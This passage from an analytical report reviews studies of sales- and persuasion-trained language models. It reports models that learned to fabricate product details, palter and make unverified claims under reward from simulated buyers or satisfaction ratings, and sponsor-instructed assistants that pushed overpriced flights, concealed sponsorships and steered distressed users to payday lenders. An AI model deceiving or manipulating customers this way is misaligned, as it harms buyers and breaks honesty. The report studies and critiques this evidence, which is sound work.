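Actual training also doesn't match the formula exactly. One light round of fine-tuning may move the model only part of the way towards the winners. It may also overshoot, because a model that learns to mention materials will mention them even for products whose descriptions don't list any.

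### One round with simulated customers

El and Zou (2025) ran roughly this procedure in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used 1,024 descriptions of electronics from Amazon for training and another 1,024 for testing. They tested two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each training product, the model wrote two one-paragraph pitches, writing out some reasoning before each one. They instructed the models to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description.

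GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read both pitches, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the pitches.

El and Zou trained on these reactions in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch $m_y$ that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other. With $a$ for the product description and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to a text, the loss that training tries to reduce is

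$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

Text feedback adds the customers' thoughts, $t_1$ to $t_{20}$, which the model has to learn to predict:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

El and Zou set $\lambda = 1$. They expected text feedback to teach the model more about what works, because a customer's thoughts can show which detail the customer liked, while a vote shows only that the pitch as a whole won. Neither loss includes a term for agreement with the product description. The customers chose based on the pitches alone, so they could not penalize invented details.

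In its pitch for a Garmin watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, it embellished the pitch with "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it fabricated a detail, describing a soft, flexible silicone that appears nowhere in the product description.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to measure how often the test pitches contained misrepresentation. They also repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biographies. In the table, the win rate is how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's for the same product.

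| Model and training | Customers | Win rate | Misrepresentation before | After | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Biographies | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | Biographies | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
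| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% | 8.5% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Demographics | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% | 6.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% | 10.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | Demographics | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% | 46.7% |

### Does the headline hold up?

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the table these figures belong to different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%. With text feedback, its sales rose by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%. El and Zou still pair the two figures in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and a search found no reply from them on this point.

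The abstract's election figures are less comparable, because the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The social media figures, however, all come from one model and one training method.

The two sales figures also use different units. A gain of 5.9 means that the trained model's win rate rose from 50% to 55.9%, a relative increase of about 12%. That is close to the 14.0% relative rise in misrepresentation. El and Zou conclude that modest gains came with "disproportionate" increases in deception, which seems too strong for Llama with the biographical customers. It fits Qwen better, whose misrepresentation rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning with almost no gain in sales, though with so little gain it is hard to describe the result as a trade-off. Across the eight rows, larger gains in sales did not come with larger rises in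 misrepresentation.

All of these relative increases are based on very few flagged pitches. With 1,024 test products, Qwen's count rose from about 9 to about 15 (0.91% to 1.43%), and Llama's rose from about 23 to 27 (a 14.0% increase). El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, Llama had 26 flagged pitches both before training and after text feedback, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the other run, in which the count rose from 18 to 28.

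The baselines also show how noisy these rates are. Untrained Qwen received no customer feedback, so its rate shouldn't depend on who the customers were, yet it was 0.91% in one set of experiments and 1.17% in the other. The pooled rate is 2.1% for the eight trained sets and 1.7% for the four baselines. If the pitches are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. But the rate rose in all eight comparisons, although pairs of them share a baseline. Training probably increased misrepresentation somewhat, but these data don't establish by how much.

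Misrepresentation can explain very little of the increase in Llama's sales. Text feedback added misrepresentation to 0.32% of its pitches. Even if each of those pitches had won over all the customers instead of half, they would have contributed only 0.16 percentage points to the gain of 5.9. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps a style that GPT-4o-mini responds well to. The experiment therefore suggests that sales training can lead to false claims, but not that they are needed to increase sales.

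The selection formula can reproduce the results for rejection fine-tuning with the biographical customers. To produce the rise in misrepresentation, misrepresenting pitches would have to win about 79% of their contests for Qwen and about 53% for Llama. With 20 independent voters, each voter would need to prefer the misrepresenting pitch about 59% of the time for Qwen and 51% for Llama. Because the results are noisy, this shows only that a weak preference would be enough.

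### What the probe and the human test measured

El and Zou's misrepresentation probe gave GPT-4o the product description and the pitch, and asked whether the pitch recommended, instructed, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive commercial practice. The wording follows Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act. Because the probe didn't ask whether every claim in the pitch appeared in the description, a judge could reasonably pass a pitch that invented a material for the product, and the true rate of unsupported claims may be well above 1% to 3%. El and Zou also labelled 20 sales pitches by hand, half positive and half negative, and agreed with the probe on 18. Ten negative cases are far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely enough when misrepresentation is this rare.

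They also tested whether people preferred the trained model's pitches, using 40 participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific, 38 of whom remained after attention checks. Each participant saw about half of 49 pairs of pitches and said which pitch in each pair would make them more likely to buy. Each pair had one pitch from untrained Llama and one from Llama after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers.

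El and Zou calculate a p-value of about 0.00016 by treating the 925 choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair, and some pitches are better than others. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the z-score would drop from 3.78 to about 1.8, just below the usual significance threshold. The preference is still more likely real than not.

This test provides almost no evidence about whether people prefer false claims. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.60%, only one or two of the 49 pitches from the trained model would contain a misrepresentation, and participants judged how appealing the pitches were, not whether they were accurate.

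The set-up also differs greatly from a conversation. Each pitch was a single message, so customers could not ask about the silicone. They had to choose between two pitches for the same product and could not decline to buy, so the "sales" are preferences between advertisements.

El and Zou mainly cite the human test in response to doubts about simulated buyers. They add that people may increasingly use AI agents to shop, in which case a simulated customer would be a reasonable substitute for a real one. But they accept that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which would lower $w$.

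El and Zou did some of the same training on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's system rejected the election job as unsafe but allowed the sales job, and the trained model's win rate rose by 5 to 8 points. They don't report a misrepresentation rate for this model.

### Training on customer satisfaction

A shop might instead train on how customers rate the conversation. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is people's ratings or a model's predictions of them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained this way on immediate satisfaction, rated before customers could find out whether the product did what the assistant promised. Training on hindsight feedback postpones the rating until they can. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with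 indifference to truth.

In the simulated shop, the customer could see only the prices of three products and asked the assistant for a particular feature, such as 5G. Liang and colleagues varied whether the assistant's record of the cheapest product listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or omitted it, with 1,200 scenarios for each case. The table gives the share of replies in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

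| Product record | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Does not mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row covers cases like the HEPA filter in the vacuum-cleaner conversation, where the assistant had no information about the feature. After training, it claimed the feature in more than four out of five such cases. Liang and colleagues conclude that training increases deception more when the record lacks the information than when it contradicts the claim. That is true in percentage points (64 against 56) and in odds. But the false claims grew by a larger multiple when the record contradicted them, nearly sixfold compared with fourfold when the information was missing. A complete product record would help, but a large problem would remain.

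These increases are much larger than El and Zou's, partly because the tests differ. Every scenario here gives the assistant an obvious opportunity to please the customer with a false yes, and the judge only has to classify one claim, which Liang and colleagues then compare with a known answer. The amount of selection also matters. El and Zou trained for a single pass over one set of winners, while reinforcement learning normally repeats the selection many times, and the formula predicts large effects under repeated selection.

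Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether the trained model had lost track of the truth or merely stopped reporting it. They asked the model about each feature as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. They compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

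where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A model that always reports its belief scores near 0, and so does one that always states the opposite, because a consistent liar also depends on the truth. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to telling the truth more than it became confused about it. This assumes that a multiple-choice probability is a fair measure of belief, which is common practice but hard to verify.

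The same training also increased *paltering*, which means using literally true statements to create a false impression. For example, an assistant might say that a fund has historically produced strong returns but leave out its high risks. Most paltering would count as a misleading omission in this report's terms. In the simulated shop, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, while the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to over 80%. On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, paltering and unverified claims each rose by less than 10%.

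Paltering, which misleads without stating anything false, also became the form of misrepresentation most strongly associated with bad purchases after RLHF. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much worse off buyers were when a reply contained each form. Before RLHF, they estimated that paltering lowered their measure of the buyer's benefit by 0.49 and unverified claims lowered it by 0.58. After RLHF, the estimates were 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for unverified claims.

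The paltering results call for caution. The regression isn't an experiment, and an assistant may palter more when the product is bad, so some of the apparent harm may come from the product itself. The labels are also unreliable, since human annotators hardly agreed on what counted as each form (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge, o3-mini, matched the majority of annotators 70% to 90% of the time. The feature claims in the table are much easier to classify, so they are stronger evidence.

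### Several turns and larger models

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, took the question to conversations of three turns. They built most of their experiments on historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and an instruction to be honest about what it presented. Another model played a juror, who replied to each argument and gave a probability of convicting the defendant. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability:

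$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief and $\mu_3$ the belief after the third turn. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, 100 steps of reinforcement learning increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. Resistance made things worse. After training against the stubborn juror, the smaller model used false information in nearly every conversation, compared with 73% after training against a juror who started at 50%. A sales agent trained on reluctant customers might go the same way.

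Wei and colleagues then had the trained models persuade a buyer to view a house, a sales task they hadn't trained on. The house had up to five known features, such as a garage or a basement, so false claims were easy to identify. Both models fabricated substantially more than before training, and the larger one fabricated more than twice as much.

They also checked whether false claims were associated with success, which is the condition $w > 0.5$ in the selection formula. Across 8,800 conversations, after adjusting for the case and the prompt, false information and misrepresentation of the evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with shifting the juror's view. So were some legitimate strategies, including logical argument. The reward doesn't depend on whether a strategy is legitimate, so training can settle on whichever kind is easier for the model to find.

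Wei and colleagues' count leaves out most of what Liang and colleagues call paltering. They treat selective framing, time pressure and claims of scarcity as acceptable strategies, so a prosecutor who omits inconvenient evidence without distorting the rest would not be counted. The same model also served as both the juror and the judge that labelled the strategies, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated receivers may not respond as people do.

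Their results complicate Liang and colleagues' claim that training leaves the model's knowledge mostly intact. When they showed models a fixed set of fabricated claims and asked whether each was true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier ones, and still more when asked in the middle of the trial. Some fabrications may therefore be mistakes the model can no longer recognise. But recognising fabrications doesn't seem to be enough to prevent manipulation. After extra training, the models spotted fabrications almost perfectly but used about as many misleading or coercive strategies per conversation as before.

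*Selling in the Wild* provides the main evidence on a larger model in real sales conversations. It reports a trial of Javo, a commercial sales agent with 32 billion parameters, but it was written by the founder of the company that sells Javo and had no independent review. Part of Javo's training used 190,000 pairs of replies from matched points in conversations, in which the preferred reply came before a booking, a lead or a stated intention to buy. This is the same kind of selection, but the company also added 34,000 examples to train the model not to make claims missing from the catalogue or offer discounts outside the shop's policy.

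On live websites, human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's, with both models using the same catalogue tools and the same filter on prices and policies. Training on sales success therefore doesn't have to make an agent less accurate than an ordinary frontier model. The constraint examples probably contributed to Javo's accuracy. A version trained without them scored slightly higher on SalesLLM (7.13 against 7.01, within the margin of error) but followed shop policy in only 58% of tasks on a separate retail benchmark, against 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training. The company didn't run that version on live sites, so the audit doesn't measure how many unsupported claims sales training alone would have produced.

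## What models do when instructed to favour the seller

A shop can make an ordinary assistant favour certain products by adding a sentence to its system prompt, which takes minutes and doesn't require training the model. The assistant then serves both a customer who wants good advice and a company that earns more from some purchases than from others.

*AI-LieDar* (2024) was an early test of how language models handle instructions that conflict with telling the truth. It used 2,160 simulated conversations with a user, based on 60 scenarios in which honesty would get in the way of the model's goal. Removing the motive for lying increased the rate of truthfulness by about 40%, while the rate of outright falsification changed less. This suggests that much of the dishonesty was evasion and partial answers. Changes in truthfulness also affected the model's success more when the goal was easy to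 measure, such as selling something.

Wu, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to sponsorship in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). Their prompts encouraged the model to favour sponsors but didn't order it to, so the model had some freedom to side with the customer.

### Seven conflicts of interest

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation normally expect each other to cooperate, and described this expectation in four maxims. The maxim of quality is to say nothing that you believe to be false or lack evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the listener needs and no more, relevance means keeping to what matters to them, and manner means being brief and clear. Wu and colleagues considered how a sponsor's interests could lead an assistant to break each maxim, and identified seven situations.

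| Situation | What would favour the company | Maxim broken |
|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent products, of which the sponsored one costs more | Recommending the dearer one | Relevance |
| The customer asks to buy from a vendor that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsor's product | Relevance |
| The customer will choose between a sponsored and an unsponsored product | Lying or using flowery language | Quality, manner |
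| The customer might hesitate if she knew about the sponsorship | Not mentioning it | Quantity, manner |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Hiding the flaw | Quantity, manner |
| The assistant can do the task itself | Sending the customer to a sponsor's service | Manner |
| A sponsor's service would probably harm the customer | Recommending it | Relevance |

Only the maxim of quality concerns false or unsupported statements. An assistant can break the other three without saying anything untrue, so the list covers misleading a buyer both with and without false statements. Some of the assignments of situations to maxims are debatable, and Wu and colleagues later treat the second situation as a breach of quantity, but the measurements don't depend on these assignments.

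### The flight-booking test

In the main experiments, the model is an assistant on a flight-booking website, and a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai. The system prompt names three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random in each trial so that a preference for particular brands doesn't distort the results. One version of the prompt mentions company guidelines that recommend favouring these airlines, another asks the model to prioritise displaying their flights, and the third asks it to guide customers towards them.

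The model then receives the times, stops and prices of two flights. The sponsored one costs between $1,200 and $1,500 and the other between $500 and $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at the midpoints of these ranges it costs about 2.25 times as much.

The prompt also describes the customer, who might be a neurosurgeon or a warehouse worker. In some trials the model answers directly, and in others it reasons first. Each combination of model, customer group and reasoning level has 100 trials, each with one request and one reply, so these experiments can't show whether a model's behaviour drifts over a longer conversation.

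Wu and colleagues report testing 23 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The oldest was GPT-3.5. The four newest, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast, came out in November 2025. Others included GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen-3 Next from 2025.

### Which flight the models recommended

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows the four newest models' results on this test and the ones described below, averaged over customer groups and reasoning levels. The rows on concealment and favourable framing include only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

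| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Raised the sponsored flight unasked | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| Framed it more favourably | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| Concealed its price | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Concealed the sponsorship | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
| Recommended payday lenders | At least 60% | 71% | At least 60% | 0–1% |

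No model in the table did well on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often and almost never recommended the lenders, but it was the most likely to leave out the sponsorship.

Models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of the better-off customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. Some of this difference may come from the customers' reasons for travelling. The better-off customers wanted to see friends or go to a concert, while the poorer ones needed to sort out an urgent problem with a landlord or care for a relative. A model could reasonably treat these trips differently whatever the customer's income.

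Reasoning widened the gap between better-off and poorer customers. It raised the rate for better-off customers by 17.5 percentage points (±10.4) and lowered it for poorer customers by 9.0 points (±10.5), although the decrease could be due to chance. The published figures for individual models are less reliable than these averages. Wu and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer customers as 27% in one place and 0% in another. Only 0% is consistent with its 74% rate for better-off customers and its overall average of 37%.

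In another test, the models were told how much money the customer had. When she could afford only the cheaper flight, they still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When she could afford neither, the average rose to 31.5%.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, including Qwen releases from February and April 2026. They conclude that the central claims generalise. The tendency to recommend the more expensive flight does, since every model did so in at least 17% of trials. But only three of the twelve did so more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original experiments.

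The rates also depend on which model judges the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the ten open-weight models' replies as recommending the sponsored flight, while gpt-oss-120b classified 65% of the same replies that way and GPT-4o-mini 71%. The evidence that models often favour sponsors is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which models do so more than half the time.

### Weighing the customer against the company

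A model might recommend the sponsored flight out of a general readiness to follow the prompt, or because it gives weight to the company's profit. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues reran the test with a stated commission of 1%, 10% or 20% and customers who had between $400 and $200,000. They write the customer's utility from buying product $k$ as its value to her, $V_k$, minus its price $c_k$ as a share of her wealth $w$. The company's utility is its base profit $B_k$ plus a commission at rate $r_k$:

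$$U^k_{\text{user}} = V_k - \frac{c_k}{w}, \qquad U^k_{\text{company}} = B_k + r_k c_k$$

They treat the model as if it maximised a weighted sum of the two, $\beta U_{\text{user}} + \gamma U_{\text{company}}$, with some randomness. Both flights have the same value and base profit, so these terms cancel, and only the sponsored flight earns a commission. The probability of recommending the sponsored flight (sp) over the other one (nsp) is then

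$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_{\text{nsp}} - c_{\text{sp}}}{w} + \gamma\, r_{\text{sp}} c_{\text{sp}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, $\beta$ is its sensitivity to the customer's loss and $\gamma$ is its sensitivity to the commission.

Suppose the flights cost $1,350 and $600 and the commission is 10%. The extra $750 is 15% of a customer's money if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000. The company earns $135 on the $1,350 flight in both cases.

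Wu and colleagues standardised both terms before fitting the model, so $\alpha$, which they report as a probability, describes a case with average stakes. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, $\alpha$ is 0.33, $\beta$ is 0.81 and $\gamma$ is 0.35. A probability of 0.33 corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.33/0.67) = -0.71$. If the customer's loss is one standard deviation above average, the log-odds fall to $-0.71 - 0.81 = -1.52$, and the probability of recommending the sponsored flight drops from 33% to 18%. If the company's gain is one standard deviation above average instead, the log-odds rise to $-0.71 + 0.35 = -0.36$, and the probability rises to 41%. If the three commission rates were equally common, a standard deviation of commission is roughly $105, so an extra $105 for the company raises the probability by about 8 points.

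With reasoning, most models responded more to the customer's loss than to the commission. In the repeat by Maier and colleagues, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. The models seem to follow the request to favour sponsors until the cost to the customer becomes obvious, and a simple profit motive is an unlikely explanation.

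The fitted numbers are less reliable than that general pattern. For most models, the two utilities predicted the choices only slightly better than a constant rate would have (McFadden's $R^2$ below 0.14). Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning has a $\beta$ and a $\gamma$ of zero because it never recommended the sponsored flight in this test, so there was no variation to explain. The zeros don't mean that it was indifferent to both parties.

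Maier and colleagues also wrongly present their $\alpha$ of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a close match to the original 0.86. The original figure is a probability, but theirs is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, which is 17 percentage points lower.

### What the replies said and left out

In the second experiment, the customer asks to book the cheaper flight with an airline that isn't a sponsor. All the models brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time. Wu and colleagues call this an obstruction. That seems harsh, since the customer can ignore the mention and one of the paper's prompts asked the model to prioritise displaying sponsors' flights. The rates they report for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning differ between the text (28% for poorer customers and 50% for better-off ones) and the results table (56% and 69%).

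Wu and colleagues found no false statements from any model about the sponsored flight's cost, duration or stops. The published results cover about 7,600 replies, so such statements must have been very rare, unless the LLM judge missed them.

However, the flight test gave the models little reason to invent anything. Every relevant fact was in the prompt, and the customer couldn't ask a follow-up question that the flight data didn't answer. In the vacuum-cleaner conversation, the model fabricated information when the customer asked about a filter that the product record didn't mention. The flight result therefore doesn't show that models would stay accurate when a shop's catalogue has gaps.

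The models also misled customers by describing the sponsored flight more favourably than the alternative. Sponsors were assigned at random, so a neutral assistant should do this at most half the time, and less often given the sponsored flight's higher price. Grok 4.1 Fast did it in 96% of the replies that mentioned the flight, and Qwen-3 Next in 66%. Much of this is embellishment, as this report defines it.

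When models mentioned the sponsored flight, on average they concealed its price in 21% of replies and the sponsorship in 65%, which Wu and colleagues say could break US advertising rules. Price concealment came mostly from older or weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 (92%) and Claude 3 Haiku (87%), and several of the newest models never concealed the price. Sponsorship concealment did not decline in the same way, possibly because an answer about flights looks incomplete without a price but not without a disclosure.

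The 65% figure depends heavily on GPT-4o, which labelled the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge 1,000 replies, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini labelled 33% and 34% of them as concealing sponsorship, but gpt-oss-120b labelled only 5% that way. The models agreed much more closely on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight.

An earlier version of their pipeline measured a concealment rate of 3%, although they expected about 96% based on the original study. The judge had been given the models' reasoning as well as their replies, and it counted the words "Sponsoring Partners" in the reasoning as disclosure to the customer. A shop that audits its own agent could easily make the same mistake.

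### Study aids and payday loans

The third experiment uses a general assistant instead of the travel assistant. Its system prompt includes an instruction to promote certain sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the sponsors are study services and the user needs help with a maths problem. Every model tried to solve the problem rather than withholding help to send the user to a sponsor. Some also advertised a study service, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

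In the other version, the sponsors are two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high cost, and the user has run out of money. The user might be a few hundred dollars short on rent, need insulin for a younger brother or have gambled away all his savings. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in 0% to 1% of replies. Every other model that Wu and colleagues show for this test recommended them at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning.

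Maier and colleagues report even higher rates, with 200 of 200 replies for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o together and 958 of 1,000 for the open-weight models. Their program searched for the lenders' names and for general terms such as "payday loan", so it would also count a reply that warned the user to avoid payday loans. They checked 30 random replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but even if the program classified all 30 correctly, the true error rate could be almost 10%. That rate would still be far too small to explain the result, unless warnings were much more common in the loan replies than in the sample.

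### Telling the model to put the customer first

An operator can try to correct the problem with another instruction. Wu and colleagues ended the flight prompt with a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests, only in the website's, or equally in both. Many models moved in the intended direction, though often not all the way. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every added instruction, often in over 90% of trials even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often under all three instructions, including the one that favoured the website.

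The reason for this is unclear. The request to favour sponsors stayed in the prompt, so the customer-first version contained two conflicting instructions. In *AI-LieDar*, stronger models were easier to steer towards truthfulness, but the GPT results show that this does not always hold. An operator who adds a customer-first instruction has to measure its effect on each model. With GPT-4o, Maier and colleagues found that the instruction reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

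Maier and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the customer's message. The most effective one asked for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight. It reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. They credit much of this to the table, as their title suggests, but the sentence also tells the model which flight to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well for the open-weight models, reducing the rate to 2.4%. The experiment therefore shows that models usually obey a customer who states a clear rule, but it leaves open whether a table alone would protect someone who wants advice because she has no rule in mind.

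### A test on a newer model

A search found no full rerun of these experiments on models released since mid-2026. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) used a newer model, gpt-6-sol, but tested a different kind of influence. The model asks a simulated customer one question about her preferences. A separate recommender then chooses between two products based on her answer, but is not told which one is sponsored.

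The assistant's choice of question can be enough to decide which product the recommender picks. Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, a rival pair has better sound, and both have the same battery life. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the customer may truthfully say comfort. The recommender will then choose the sponsored pair, even if the customer cares most about sound, which the assistant didn't ask about.

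None of the 40 choices changed when the prompt said only that the platform benefits from one product and that the assistant should remain helpful. When the prompt told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the sponsored product's share of choices rose from 40% to 70%. An LLM judge checked 20 recommendations from this second condition and correctly found them all consistent with the customer's answers. Only a separate check of what the question had covered revealed the omission.

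The mild prompt had no observed effect, which is encouraging but weak evidence that newer models resist sponsorship. The 40 cases come from only 20 combinations of products and preferences, so an effect in several percent of cases could have gone unnoticed. The commercial instruction also went to the model that asked the question, while in the flight test it went to the model that made the recommendation.

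### Whose instructions should count

One defence of these models is that they did what the operator asked. A shop assistant who shows customers the house brand first is doing her job, and a company can't build a product on a model that ignores its instructions. The model developers' published rules partly support this defence.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the platform's instructions come first, then those of the developer (the company that builds a product on the model), then the user's. When instructions conflict, *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with more authority. Some hard rules apply to both developers and users. For example, the OpenAI *Model Spec* (2025) says its models should never facilitate critical and high-severity harms such as acts of violence. An overpriced flight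 is far less serious, so how the model should treat it depends on the lower-level principles and defaults.

Anthropic also expects its model to serve several parties. *Claude new constitution* names three "principals" (Anthropic, operators and end users) and describes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document has a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic published it two months after releasing Claude 4.5 Opus, so the results above aren't a test of the published version.

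Obedience explains the models' recommendations better than it explains their concealment. The operator instructed the models to favour sponsors but never instructed them to hide a price or a sponsorship. Some of the missing disclosures would be excusable if the website labelled sponsored flights elsewhere on the page, but nothing in the prompt suggested that it did. Recommending payday loans is even harder to defend as obedience. The operator had allowed promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that sent a gambler to a predatory lender also violated the operator's instruction.

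Whether an assistant is wrong to recommend the more expensive flight depends on whom it works for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) considers an AI agent that buys an item for a user from the more expensive of two sellers because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user pays less than her stated maximum, so the agent has been helpful, but it has still breached the duty of loyalty that a human agent would owe her. A booking site's assistant is arguably closer to a shop clerk, who owes the customer no such duty. But this comparison works only if the customer knows that the assistant works for the seller, and *AISPA* (2026) points out that she cannot see the system prompt.

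This is why several proposals focus on disclosure. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when an agent works for a company. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) takes a similar position from the merchant's perspective. It argues that general assistants should stay neutral, and that brands that want to sell should use a separate agent with an openly commercial role and verified product facts.

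Disclosure would solve much of the flight problem, because a customer who knows about the commission can discount the advice and look at the price. It would help far less with the loans. As Maier and colleagues note, someone in financial distress can't compare offers, and knowing the lender paid for the recommendation doesn't make the loan cheaper.

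## Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

A company that keeps its sales agent honest loses whatever sales it would have won with claims that the product record doesn't support. El and Zou's experiment contained too few false pitches to show whether real people prefer them to honest ones. Most of the better evidence comes from political persuasion. It suggests that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, but no better, so lying helps mainly when a persuader has too few true claims to make.

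### Counting claims in 91,000 conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model that tried to change their view, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most advanced models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which newer models have since overtaken. *Science* published the paper later in 2025.

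GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of it with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50 and were counted as accurate, a lenient threshold that a half-true claim can pass. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so this check is less informative about the other models. The ratings measure factuality rather than faithfulness, because a political argument has no product record to compare it with.

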